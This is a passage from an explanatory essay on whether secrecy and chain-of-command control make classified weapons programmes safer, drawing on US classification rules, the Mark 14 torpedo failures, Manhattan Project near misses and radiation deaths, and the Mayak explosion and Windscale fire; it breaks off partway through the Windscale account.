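# Whether secrecy and hierarchical control prevent safety failures in classified weapons programmes

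## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments have developed many of their most dangerous technologies in secret and under a chain of command, including torpedoes in the 1920s, the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and later missiles, submarines, biological weapons, aircraft and satellites. Some of these programmes had grave accidents, and some ran for decades with very few. Defenders of this approach argue that it is the safest way to handle a dangerous technology, because a small group of vetted people under orders will take more care than competing companies or an open community of scientists. Since 2022, some supporters of a state project for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) have drawn on the same idea.

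Classification is a legal system that restricts information to people with clearance and a need to know it. Under hierarchical control, officials make and enforce decisions through a single chain of command. Either can exist without the other. For example, an airline can have strict command and few secrets, and a software company can guard its code closely but let its engineers argue with their managers.

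The claim has three versions. The secrecy claim is that keeping a programme secret makes it safer, whoever runs it. The command claim is that a chain of command makes a programme safer, whether or not it is secret. The combined claim is that each needs the other, because secrecy keeps the group small and stable, and command supplies the discipline that a closed group might otherwise lose.

Testing the effect of secrecy requires comparing secret and open programmes with equally strict command, while testing the effect of command requires comparing strict and loose programmes that are equally secret. These comparisons are difficult because most weapons programmes were both secret and hierarchical, so an accident or a clean record does not show which of the two was responsible. One well-documented disaster is enough to refute the claim that secrecy and command prevent safety failures altogether,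 but testing whether they make failures rarer requires failure rates, which are hard to obtain.

### Safety, quality and security

A safety failure is unintended harm, or a defect that could have caused it. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. If a missile misses its target because of a poor gyroscope, or a programme never delivers a missile, that is a quality failure. Security means protection against theft, spying and sabotage.

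Classification is a security measure and is not designed to prevent fires or explosions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, it aims to reduce the chance that people or foreign states will get government information without authorisation and use it to harm the United States.

Security and safety can conflict. Suppose a secret aircraft crashes near a town, and its skin gives off poisonous smoke as it burns. The local firefighters have no clearances. If the officer in charge tells them nothing about the skin, the material stays secret but the firefighters breathe the smoke. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office publishes as *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows an agency head or a delegate to disclose secrets to uncleared people when there is an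 imminent threat to life. The disclosure has to be as small as possible, and to protect the firefighters, someone has to obtain it while the wreck is still burning.

### One engineer and one defect

The same order sets three levels of classification according to the damage that disclosure could do to national security: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A person needs a favourable vetting decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing information at any level.

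Compartmentalisation applies the need-to-know principle by dividing a secret project so that each worker knows only what their task requires. The US Army applied it to the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) repeats Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon.

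A special access programme has stricter access rules than its classification level requires. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes acknowledged programmes, whose existence is public but whose details are secret, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is also secret. The Secretary of Defense can "waive" an unacknowledged programme, which exempts it from the normal reports to Congress.

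Ruth Akers, an invented engineer, works for a contractor on an unmanned submarine in an unacknowledged programme. She gained access because someone already in the programme nominated her and an approving official agreed that she needed to know. She finds that a battery cell can catch fire if a technician charges it too soon after a cold dive.

She can tell her colleagues on the submarine if she confirms each listener's identity, clearance and need to know each time, according to a security pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault, a website that collects released government documents. She can also tell her managers, and may have to, because the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires contractor staff to inform a responsible company official immediately of any event that could affect the safety of the facility.

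If managers ignore an employee's concern about a battery, she can use a special hotline without their approval. Staff in these programmes must report fraud, waste, abuse and corruption through special channels instead of the ordinary hotline, and security officers post the details in every secure facility. However, an honest disagreement about a battery is not obviously fraud or waste.

Perhaps she wants a second opinion from a battery chemist at a university. Someone inside would have to nominate him, and he would need a clearance and his own approval. In what the Department of Defense calls "strategic enabler" programmes, the approving official may not take into account that a newcomer could help separate programmes work together.

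Several people have the power to act on her warning. The programme manager can stop the charging. An oversight authority, usually an under secretary of defence, ranks above the manager, and the Deputy Secretary ranks above that authority. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) also gives a role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who selects secret acquisition programmes for test oversight. Although it belongs to the same department as the programme, the Director's office comes close to outside inspection, meaning examination by people who have access to the secrets but do not answer to the programme's managers.

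Congress has less direct access. Department employees who intend to brief a cleared member or staffer must first notify the department's special access offices. For a waived programme, only the chair, the ranking minority member, the staff directors and one security manager of each defence and intelligence committee have access, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves others. Staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, can get access for specific projects.

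Other people never hear of the defect. Suppose a second secret programme uses the same cell in a buoy. Access to a programme can extend to its subordinate parts, but not to other programmes at the same level. Akers's warning would have to be passed up to an official who can see both programmes and knows that both use the cell, and then down to the second programme. The department has tried to reduce this problem by grouping similar secrets into a single programme. But a civilian firm that buys the cell for its own vehicles is outside the system altogether, as are the people who live beside the depot.

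### How secrecy and command could help or harm

Akers's case shows why the arrangement might work. The executive order requires the number of people with access to a special access programme to be "reasonably small", so few people are near the battery. That limits how many people can mishandle it or be injured by it, but doesn't make the cell less likely to burn. Responsibility is clear because every programme has an assigned overseer. The state is the customer, so nobody has to deliver the submarine before a rival firm does. This last advantage is easy to exaggerate, because contractors still want the next contract and generals have deadlines.

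The best argument for command is probably that it can enforce procedure. If the manager bans charging batteries after cold dives, the technicians have to obey. Such a system can be very strict. Under the security manual, site security officers inspect their own facilities every year, and a programme security officer reviews the corrective work every 30 days until it is satisfactory. But those inspections cover locks, documents and computers. Whether a programme enforces battery rules as strictly as document rules depends on what its commanders care about, and secrecy does not determine that. A command can also order an inquiry purely to learn from a failure. In its manual on weapons mishaps, the Department of the Air Force (2024) states that the sole purpose of its safety investigations is to prevent future mishaps.

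However, secrecy reduces the number of people who might spot a mistake. Robert Oppenheimer, scientific director of the bomb project, made a similar point to General Leslie Groves, its overall head. According to Shapin, Oppenheimer argued that technical progress required scientists to talk freely across specialisms, and he won the argument. His concern was progress, which is closer to quality than to safety, but restrictions that keep physicists from discussing technical problems also keep them from discussing hazards.

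Reviewers with a legal right to examine secret programmes are often checking for things other than safety failures. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Secretary of Defense to give the defence committees a brief description of each special access programme every year, with its major milestones and costs, but does not list accidents among the required contents. A note in the Code refers to a law setting an end to these annual reports in December 2021, although the committees must still have 30 days' notice of a new programme. The Information Security Oversight Office also has a right of access, but its job is to check classification, and an agency can restrict that access to the office's director alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017) reported that a new Air Force directive did not acknowledge the office's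 right of access, an omission the director called an error.

Secrecy may also limit what others learn from an accident. Not all civil crash investigators hold clearances, as the U.S. Air Force (2004) noted in an instruction on joint inquiries, so officials must limit what some of them see when classified material is involved. The investigators best placed to pass lessons on to civil aviation may then miss part of the cause.

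Warnings tend to get weaker as they pass up a hierarchy. Akers writes that a cell can catch fire, her manager reports a thermal problem under review, and the under secretary reads that battery work continues. If each of four managers passes a warning on intact four times in five, it reaches the top intact only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Hierarchy causes this problem in open organisations too. But if there is also an independent outside route, such as a newspaper or a regulator, that works half the time, the chance that the warning gets through rises to about 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the general point that secrecy damages safety most when it blocks the other ways a warning could get past a poor chain of command.

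Finally, officials can use secrecy to hide failures from the people who fund a programme and the people it harms. According to Shapin, the leaders of the bomb project worried that telling too many American officials would endanger its funding. The review of Wellerstein's history in the Los Angeles Review of Books reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme after the war, glossed over the harm from nuclear waste and radiation, and suppressed documents about doctors who had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium. Executive Order 13526 now bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. People authorised to hold a secret may challenge its classification, and are expected to, but the people harmed by the secrecy are usually not among them.

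These mechanisms are all plausible, but the size of their effects is unknown. Organisational theorists also disagree about them, and normal accident theory and high reliability theory make opposite predictions about well-run hazardous systems. The claim therefore has to be tested against the historical record, which has its own faults.

### Why the record misleads

Secrecy can make a weapons programme look safe because its failures are hidden, or dangerous because the few widely known accidents are the ones too large to hide. Declassification also distorts the record. Hazel O'Leary, US Secretary of Energy, released many nuclear records between 1993 and 1997. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recalls that environmentalists asked for environmental data and arms controllers for stockpile figures, while some material interested nobody. The public record is therefore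 likely to be fullest where outsiders pushed hardest, which may not be where the hazards were worst.

An accident count also means little without a denominator, such as the number of flights, tests or years of operation. For example, an open programme might have six accidents in 3,000 operations, or two per thousand, while a secret programme has two publicly known accidents. The secret programme could be safer or more dangerous, depending on how many operations it carried out and what share of its accidents became public. If half became public and it carried out 4,000 operations, it had four accidents, or one per thousand, which is half the open programme's rate. If only a fifth became public and it carried out 2,000 operations, it had ten accidents, or five per thousand, which is two and a half times the open programme's rate.

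Outsiders often lack these numbers because they are secret. The Department of Defense includes the numbers of people and programmes among the facts that all special access programmes should protect. Even cleared overseers have been refused such figures. The Los Angeles Review of Books recounts that by 1951 Secretary of Defense George Marshall had refused to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy the size of the nuclear stockpile, which it had a legal right to know. O'Leary's releases, however, included a complete list of American nuclear explosive tests, the kind of total needed to calculate a rate.

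Even an accurate accident rate does not show what caused the accidents. Engineers racing an enemy to build something new would have accidents even if they worked openly. If their programme is secret, it is easy to blame secrecy for accidents caused by haste or unfamiliar hazards. It is also easy to credit secrecy for a good safety record that may be due to a large budget and hand-picked staff.

Matched comparisons help test the claim. The best ones compare two programmes that handled a similar hazard in the same years and differed mainly in secrecy or command structure, or compare one programme before and after outside inspectors arrived. Haste and novelty then affect both sides about equally, so they explain little of any difference in safety. Close matches are rare and never exact, but even a rough match gives better evidence of cause than a long list of disasters.

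Declassified internal records can reveal hidden failures, including near misses that newspapers never reported. People wrote these records for colleagues who had to act, and did not expect the public to read them. The records can also show who knew of a defect, when they knew, and what the next manager did about it. They are almost the only way to check whether people played down bad news when reporting it to their superiors.

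The available records are still incomplete, because officials choose what to release. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined whether security inspections at special access contractors were working. The report was classified, though its title was public. According to The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* page, a Freedom of Information Act request produced a redacted nine-page copy after almost four months. An internal paper that describes a hazard is strong evidence that the hazard existed, but, at least while part of the file remains closed, the absence of such a paper is only weak evidence that a programme was safe.

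## The Mark 14 torpedo and the Manhattan Project, 1926 to 1946

Between the wars, a single government factory, the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the US Navy's torpedoes. It answered to the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. When American submarines went to war with Japan in December 1941, their main weapon was Newport's Mark 14 torpedo. It had three serious faults, which the Navy took almost two years to find and fix. These were mainly quality failures, because torpedoes failed to sink ships they should have sunk. They also endangered crews, since a dud or an early explosion alerted the enemy to a submarine nearby.

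Only one of the three faults was in a secret part. The other two were in ordinary parts from the same factory, so the case gives a rough way to separate the effects of secrecy from those of a tight budget and a monopoly supplier.

### The secret exploder

In the early 1920s navies were strengthening the sides of their warships against torpedoes. As the U.S. Naval Institute explains, a torpedo that exploded a few feet beneath the hull could break the keel and destroy a ship with one shot. In June 1922 the Bureau told Newport to develop an exploder that would fire beneath a ship without touching it. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. In the device that became the Mark 6 exploder, a coil responded to this distortion as the torpedo approached, and vacuum tubes amplified the signal enough to release the firing pin. The Mark 6 also had a contact mechanism, which fired the warhead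 if the torpedo struck the ship.

Newport tested the exploder twice against an old submarine in 1926. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, one torpedo passed under the hulk without exploding and the other sank it. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history of the war, mentions only the success and says that Newport never made another destructive test of the exploder in peacetime. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to the League's history of American torpedoes. The Navy offered an old destroyer as a target, but it forbade a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if it sank, and the Bureau declined. A cruiser later fired about a hundred practice shots near the equator, with instruments in place of the main charge.

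Secrecy kept the exploder away from the people most likely to find its faults. The Bureau feared that enemies would redesign their hulls if they learned of the exploder, so it gave the fleet a dummy, the Mark 5, which was identical except for the magnetic part. Newport's staff wrote a manual for the exploder but kept it locked in a safe. Even the men working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of the project, and a small group did all the assembly and testing in seclusion.

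In 1939 Newport reported that the exploder was going off early for no known reason, and the head of the Bureau arranged for a physicist to visit. The physicist and his assistants found four causes in about a week. He also reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate. Selected fleet officers began training on the exploder only in the summer of 1941, too late for the fleet to try it out before the war. By then Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders of their own, so keeping the device secret had protected little.

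### Three faults, one behind another

The Mark 14 ran too deep. It controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, but water flowing over a moving torpedo presses on it unevenly, more at the nose and less along the tapering tail. Newport's designers had moved the sensor towards the tail, so at speed it registered too little pressure, and the controls steered the torpedo down as if it were too shallow. This error grows with the square of the speed, so it was nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. Heavier warheads made the problem worse, because the Bureau kept adding explosive while Newport went on testing with lighter practice heads.

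Newport checked depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a point on the test head where the error was almost the same, so the two instruments agreed and were both wrong. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave an independent measurement, but it discounted the net results when they differed from the recorder's. In 1938 a destroyer command off California saw torpedoes come up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads, but the Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

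In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. The Bureau gave them that figure the following spring, but it was much too low. Charles Lockwood, who took command of American submarines in the south-west Pacific in 1942, kept getting reports of well-aimed torpedoes passing under their targets. *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (Trotter, 2025) describes his response. On 20 and 21 June 1942 the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through a fishing net at Albany, in Western Australia. They ran 11 feet too deep on average. According to the World War II Database, the first was set for 10 feet and cut the net at 25.

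The Bureau rejected the tests and suggested that Lockwood save his torpedoes. Lockwood ordered more tests on 18 July, and the torpedoes ran deep again. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. *Skipjack*'s captain, James Coe, had already complained in a patrol report that an 8,500-mile voyage into enemy waters was a poor way to learn what a torpedo station could find out any morning.

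Correcting the depth revealed faults in the magnetic exploder. While torpedoes ran far below their targets, nobody could tell whether the exploder worked. Once they ran shallower, they entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their shots went off early, while the Bureau thought no more than 2 per cent did. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. Latitude also affected the exploder, because it responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. These changes are sharpest where the earth's field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport. Much of the submarine war took place nearer the equator, where the field is closer to horizontal.

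Lockwood, by then commanding the submarines at Pearl Harbor, supported his case with decoded Japanese radio messages reporting early explosions. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* dates the order to switch off the magnetic feature to 24 June 1943, a month earlier than the Bureau's history does. Submarines now depended on the contact mechanism, which also failed.

On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa*, commanded by Dan Daspit, found one of the largest tankers afloat. Two early torpedoes hit and exploded, stopping it. Daspit then fired torpedoes one at a time at the stationary ship. The Submarine Force Museum quotes his log, which records shot after shot as a hit with no apparent effect. He fired 15 torpedoes, claimed 12 hits, and took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

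That torpedo was in good condition, so Lockwood's staff tested the exploder. On 31 August the submarine *Muskallunge* fired three live torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, and one failed to explode. The staff also dropped warheads, filled with inert material instead of explosive, from a crane onto steel plate. The Bureau's history gives the drop as 900 feet, probably a misprint for 90, because a 90-foot fall ends at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed. About 70 per cent of the exploders failed when the warhead landed squarely and about half as many when it struck at an angle, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The contact mechanism had worked at 33.5 knots, but at 46.3 knots the forces in a square hit were almost twice as great, enough to bend the guides that the firing pins moved along. A lighter firing-pin block fixed the problem, and by January 1944 the torpedo was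 reliable.

The Bureau therefore resisted the submariners on depth for about eight months after Pearl Harbor, and on the exploder for longer. Some captains joked that it defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the submarine *Sargo*, got into trouble for switching off the magnetic feature on his first war patrol. Eighteen months later, the Pacific commander ordered everyone at Pearl Harbor to switch it off.

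The Bureau had some grounds for doubt. Some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others reported under 10 per cent. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command itself counted only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. The Bureau's history concedes that such official figures were inaccurate.

### What secrecy caused

Secrecy contributed little to the depth fault. The Mark 10, an older torpedo with a simple contact exploder, also ran too deep, by four feet, and the Bureau warned the fleet about it only in January 1942, more than 25 years after the weapon entered service. Thrift is a better explanation, because the practice heads were light so that torpedoes would float and crews could recover them. Thrift also explains the contact fault. The fleet already had the same contact mechanism in its dummy exploders and could have found the weakness by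 firing at something solid, but practice shots always ran under the target to avoid damaging the torpedo or the ship.

Newport's monopoly made both faults harder to find. From 1923 no other organisation designed torpedoes for the Navy or checked Newport's results. The theory that explained the false pressure readings was available in the 1930s, but according to the League's history, most of the design engineers probably did not know it.

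Secrecy did the most harm in the case of the magnetic exploder. Crews spent years firing practice torpedoes under ships, and would have tested the exploder many times if they had been allowed to use it. Secrecy probably affected the design as well. The magnetic signal tripped the ordinary contact mechanism through a solenoid and lever, and the League's history suggests that Newport chose this indirect arrangement so that it could issue a dummy without the secret part. Later versions sent the current straight to the detonator and were more reliable.

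Even so, classification did not make all of this inevitable. The Naval Research Laboratory was developing radar in secret during the same period, but in 1937 it gave the Army Signal Corps and Bell Telephone Laboratories a full account of its work. The Bureau brought three companies into a comparably secret project on gunnery control. Newport's secrecy did more damage because Newport also had a monopoly and judged its own work. The German navy's torpedoes had almost the same three faults, and many of its shore staff reacted in the same way, so the problem was not uniquely American.

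The chain of command both prolonged the failure and ended it. The Bureau could reject complaints because captains had no authority over it, but King had that authority, and Lockwood could order his own tests. In 1943 the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, told Newport that its record discredited both Newport and the Bureau, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests under conditions close to battle. An officer in the torpedo division recalled for the Naval Submarine League that after the war he asked the director of each design organisation to be aboard the firing vessel during live tests.

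### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used stricter secrecy on a much larger scale. General Groves made compartmentalisation the rule. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he defended it as both good management and good security, because it kept scientists to their own tasks.

Secrecy had slowed the American effort before Groves arrived. In 1941 British scientists sent Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, a report on how to build a uranium bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, had to fly over and tell them. By then the Americans had spent two years without considering the approach that worked.

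Oppenheimer won an exception to Groves's rule for the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. According to Shapin, the heads of its research divisions shared problems and suggestions at regular colloquia. This openness extended only to senior people at the laboratory, and many physicists did not learn what other parts of the project had done until the government published its official account just after Hiroshima. Strict rules elsewhere did not keep the project's secrets, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was passing on design information. Still, the exception left one project, under one commander, with two information rules. Los Alamos scientists could discuss enriched uranium with each other, while the workers producing it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mostly could not.

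### Enriched uranium and water at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape through the surface, and others are absorbed without splitting a nucleus. If enough uranium is close together, each split leads on average to at least one more, and the reaction sustains itself. Engineers call the smallest amount that does this a critical mass.

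Water greatly reduces the critical mass of enriched uranium, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons leave a split nucleus at high speed. A hydrogen nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron, so a neutron that hits one loses about half its energy on average, much as one billiard ball does when it strikes another. After about 20 collisions the neutron is moving slowly, and a slow neutron is several hundred times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kilograms to become critical, but less than one kilogram is enough when the uranium is dissolved in water and surrounded by more water.

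The burst of radiation from an accident with wet uranium could have killed anyone standing nearby, but it would not have been an atomic explosion. Ord notes that a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had reacted.

In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, described how the danger came to light. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution. They told him they would handle the purified material in the same way. In Feynman's account, the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at once. Nobody had told the staff about slow neutrons. The workers could not easily have worked out the danger, since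 most of them did not know they were making material for a bomb. Yet from late 1943 a reactor that ran on slow neutrons operated a few miles away on the same government reservation.

Los Alamos sent Segrè back to survey the whole plant while one group calculated how much material could safely collect in one place in solution and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. Before he left, Oppenheimer told him to say, if anyone objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave and advised the engineers to space out the storage boxes and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to solutions. When he returned some months later, the engineers had redesigned the plant.

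Feynman gave the lecture as entertainment thirty years afterwards, so its details need checking. Wartime measurements support the physics. In May 1944 Los Alamos ran a small experimental reactor on about 565 grams of uranium-235 in solution. Feynman said that water cut the amount needed to less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth, which is close to the true figure of about a sixtieth. His guess of 20 kilograms for a bomb was too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The measurements cannot confirm what the officer said, or that nobody at the plant had thought of the danger. The main evidence for those claims is Feynman's memory.

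If he was broadly right, this was a near miss that compartmentalisation helped to create, because chemical engineers had designed a process for a material without knowing its most dangerous property. But once the information reached the right officer, the chain of command removed the hazard quickly, without having to persuade a board of directors or wait for a regulator.

Information alone was not enough to prevent such accidents. On 6 June 1945 Los Alamos experimenters, who understood slow neutrons, surrounded a stack of enriched uranium blocks with water. Water seeped between the blocks, and the stack became critical sooner than they expected. According to the laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), three people received significant radiation doses, but none died.

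### Three accidents and four deaths

On 2 September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at a Navy pilot plant in Philadelphia that was testing another way to enrich uranium. The blast broke nearby steam pipes, and the uranium hexafluoride reacted with the steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which burned the men in the room. Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs died, and about a dozen others were injured. Investigators blamed the cylinder, which was made of nickel-lined steel because the Army had taken the supply of solid nickel ones. Shortage and haste therefore explain the explosion better than secrecy does. Secrecy may have affected the treatment, since the naval hospital had no procedure for this kind of exposure and the project's doctors had to develop one afterwards.

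The other two deaths followed experiments at Los Alamos in which physicists surrounded a plutonium core with material that reflected neutrons back into it, to measure how close the core was to becoming critical. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working at night, with only a guard in the room, when he dropped a heavy tungsten carbide brick onto the assembly. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, with seven other people in the room, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using the blade of a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later.

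Daghlian and Slotin both understood the hazard, and Slotin also had Daghlian's death as a warning. Secrecy kept nothing from them that they needed to know. A strict command could have banned hand assembly after the first death, but Los Alamos stopped it only after the second, when it moved such experiments to remote control. Slotin's death is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that hierarchical control prevents safety failures than against the same claim about secrecy.

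### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough for fusion to keep it hot, the reaction could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible, but project scientists kept working on the question.

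The fullest surviving calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed physically possible. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but by a factor of only 1.6 at the worst point. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely, but could not exclude some more complicated kind of burning, and recommended further work.

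Physicists carried out this safety review entirely inside a secret project. They took a catastrophic risk seriously, used pessimistic assumptions and reached the right answer. Outside reviewers might not have added much, because many of the physicists best able to check the calculation already worked on the project. The review's weakness was that the people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, and nobody outside had a say in how much risk was acceptable. The 1946 paper is dated a year after the first test, so it can't have justified going ahead. That decision rested on earlier calculations and the confidence of a few senior physicists.

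### Speed and few radiation deaths

Defenders of secrecy and command can point to the Manhattan Project's achievements. By Ord's figures, it employed a thousandth of the American population at its peak. It developed two very different kinds of bomb in about three years and completed the first of each within three days of the other. Its staff handled materials that nobody had possessed in more than microscopic amounts a few years earlier. Yet only Daghlian and Slotin died of acute radiation exposure, and both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender.

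That is a strong record for a crash programme, and it shows that secret projects under military command need not be reckless. It is weaker evidence that secrecy or command produced the safety. The project also had many of the world's best physicists and, in its last three years, more than a hundred times the funding of the previous three. The count of two acute deaths also excludes any cancers that developed later. The hazard at Oak Ridge was discovered because a physicist from the laboratory with the looser rule on sharing information visited the plant.

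## Accidents at secret plants, laboratories and launch pads, 1947 to 1986

In September 1947 British builders began work on two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, to make plutonium for a bomb that Parliament had not yet been told about. In the Urals, the Soviet Union was building a plutonium plant, now called Mayak, beside a closed city that did not appear on public maps. The two plants had their worst accidents eleven days apart in the autumn of 1957, a few weeks after a plutonium fire at the American weapons plant at Rocky Flats.

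Mayak and Windscale are close to a matched comparison because both made plutonium in secret, in the same years, under state control and in a hurry. But Soviet secrecy was almost total, while Windscale stood among dairy farms in a country with a free press. The two states also differed in wealth, law and politics, so secrecy can't explain every difference in what followed the accidents.

### The waste tank at Mayak

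Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To extract it, chemists dissolve the used fuel in acid, which leaves a highly radioactive liquid. At first, Mayak poured much of its waste into the Techa River. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, the plant discharged over 100 petabecquerels between 1949 and 1956, about 98 per cent of it in the two years to November 1951. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) Villagers downstream drank the river water, and nobody told them what was in it. The plant discharged the waste deliberately, but the harm to the villagers was a safety failure.

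Mayak later stored its most radioactive waste in steel tanks set in concrete pits. Radioactive decay keeps such waste hot, so cooling water had to flow around the tanks. The cooling of one tank failed, and nobody repaired it. Radiation made the pits almost impossible to enter, and the temperature gauges were unreliable. The waste heated up until its water boiled away, leaving a dry crust of nitrate and acetate salts. Nitrates supply oxygen and acetates burn, so the crust was a crude explosive. It became hot enough to explode on 29 September 1957. The explosion, which was chemical and involved no nuclear chain reaction, had the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT and blew off a 160-tonne concrete lid.

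The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Most fell near the tank, but roughly a tenth drifted away and contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* reports that the authorities evacuated the worst-affected settlements within ten days, by which time people there had received external doses of about 650 to 1,300 milligrays. A whole-body dose of about 4,000 milligrays, received in a short time, kills roughly half of those who get no treatment. Residents of settlements 35 to 55 kilometres away waited up to 250 days for evacuation and received 50 to 270 milligrays.

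Officials moved more than 10,000 people in all, without telling them why. A regional newspaper explained a strange glow in the sky as the northern lights. Estimates of deaths vary widely, and none is based on good records.

The CIA had reports of an accident by the early 1960s but did not publish them. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the accident in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The Soviet government did not confirm the accident until 1989.

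Mayak's engineers knew that the waste gave off heat and had built a cooling system for it, so secrecy was not the direct cause of the explosion. Outside inspectors might have got the cooling and the gauges repaired, but there is no direct evidence for this. Secrecy clearly added to the harm, because people who knew nothing of the fallout had no reason to avoid contaminated food or stay indoors. For decades it also kept the lesson from other countries, including Britain and the United States, which stored similar waste in tanks.

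Hiding such a release has since become harder. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that weather models traced it to the southern Urals, where Mayak is, and that the isotopes matched those from civilian fuel reprocessing. Russian authorities have repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved.

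### The Windscale fire

Each Windscale reactor, or "pile", was a large stack of graphite blocks. Horizontal channels through the graphite held uranium metal in aluminium cans. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and up a tall chimney.

As the graphite slowed the neutrons, they knocked its carbon atoms out of position, and the displaced atoms stored energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms fall back into place and release this energy as heat. Physicists call it Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who predicted the effect while working on the American bomb project. In 1952 a Windscale pile released some of its stored energy unexpectedly. After that, staff periodically released it on purpose by warming the graphite.

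Secrecy between allies made the Wigner effect in reactor graphite harder to manage. The McMahon Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear data, even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime project. British designers knew of the effect, but they had little data on how graphite behaved after years in a reactor.

Several warnings preceded the fire. Successive releases of the energy stored in the graphite had become less predictable, and some pockets of graphite kept their energy. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, so Windscale was also making tritium from cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. Its engineers had also trimmed the fuel cans to increase the pile's output. In the mid-1950s, surveys near the site found particles of fuel that had escaped up the chimneys, and officials did not publish the finding.

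On 7 October 1957 operators began the ninth release in Pile 1. They shut down the main fans and ran the pile at low power to warm it. The next morning they judged from their instruments that the release was dying away, so they heated the pile again. But the temperature sensors were in the places that got hottest in normal running, and other places could be hotter during a release. The second heating probably burst a can, and the uranium inside began to burn. Some later analysts think a lithium and magnesium cartridge caught fire first.

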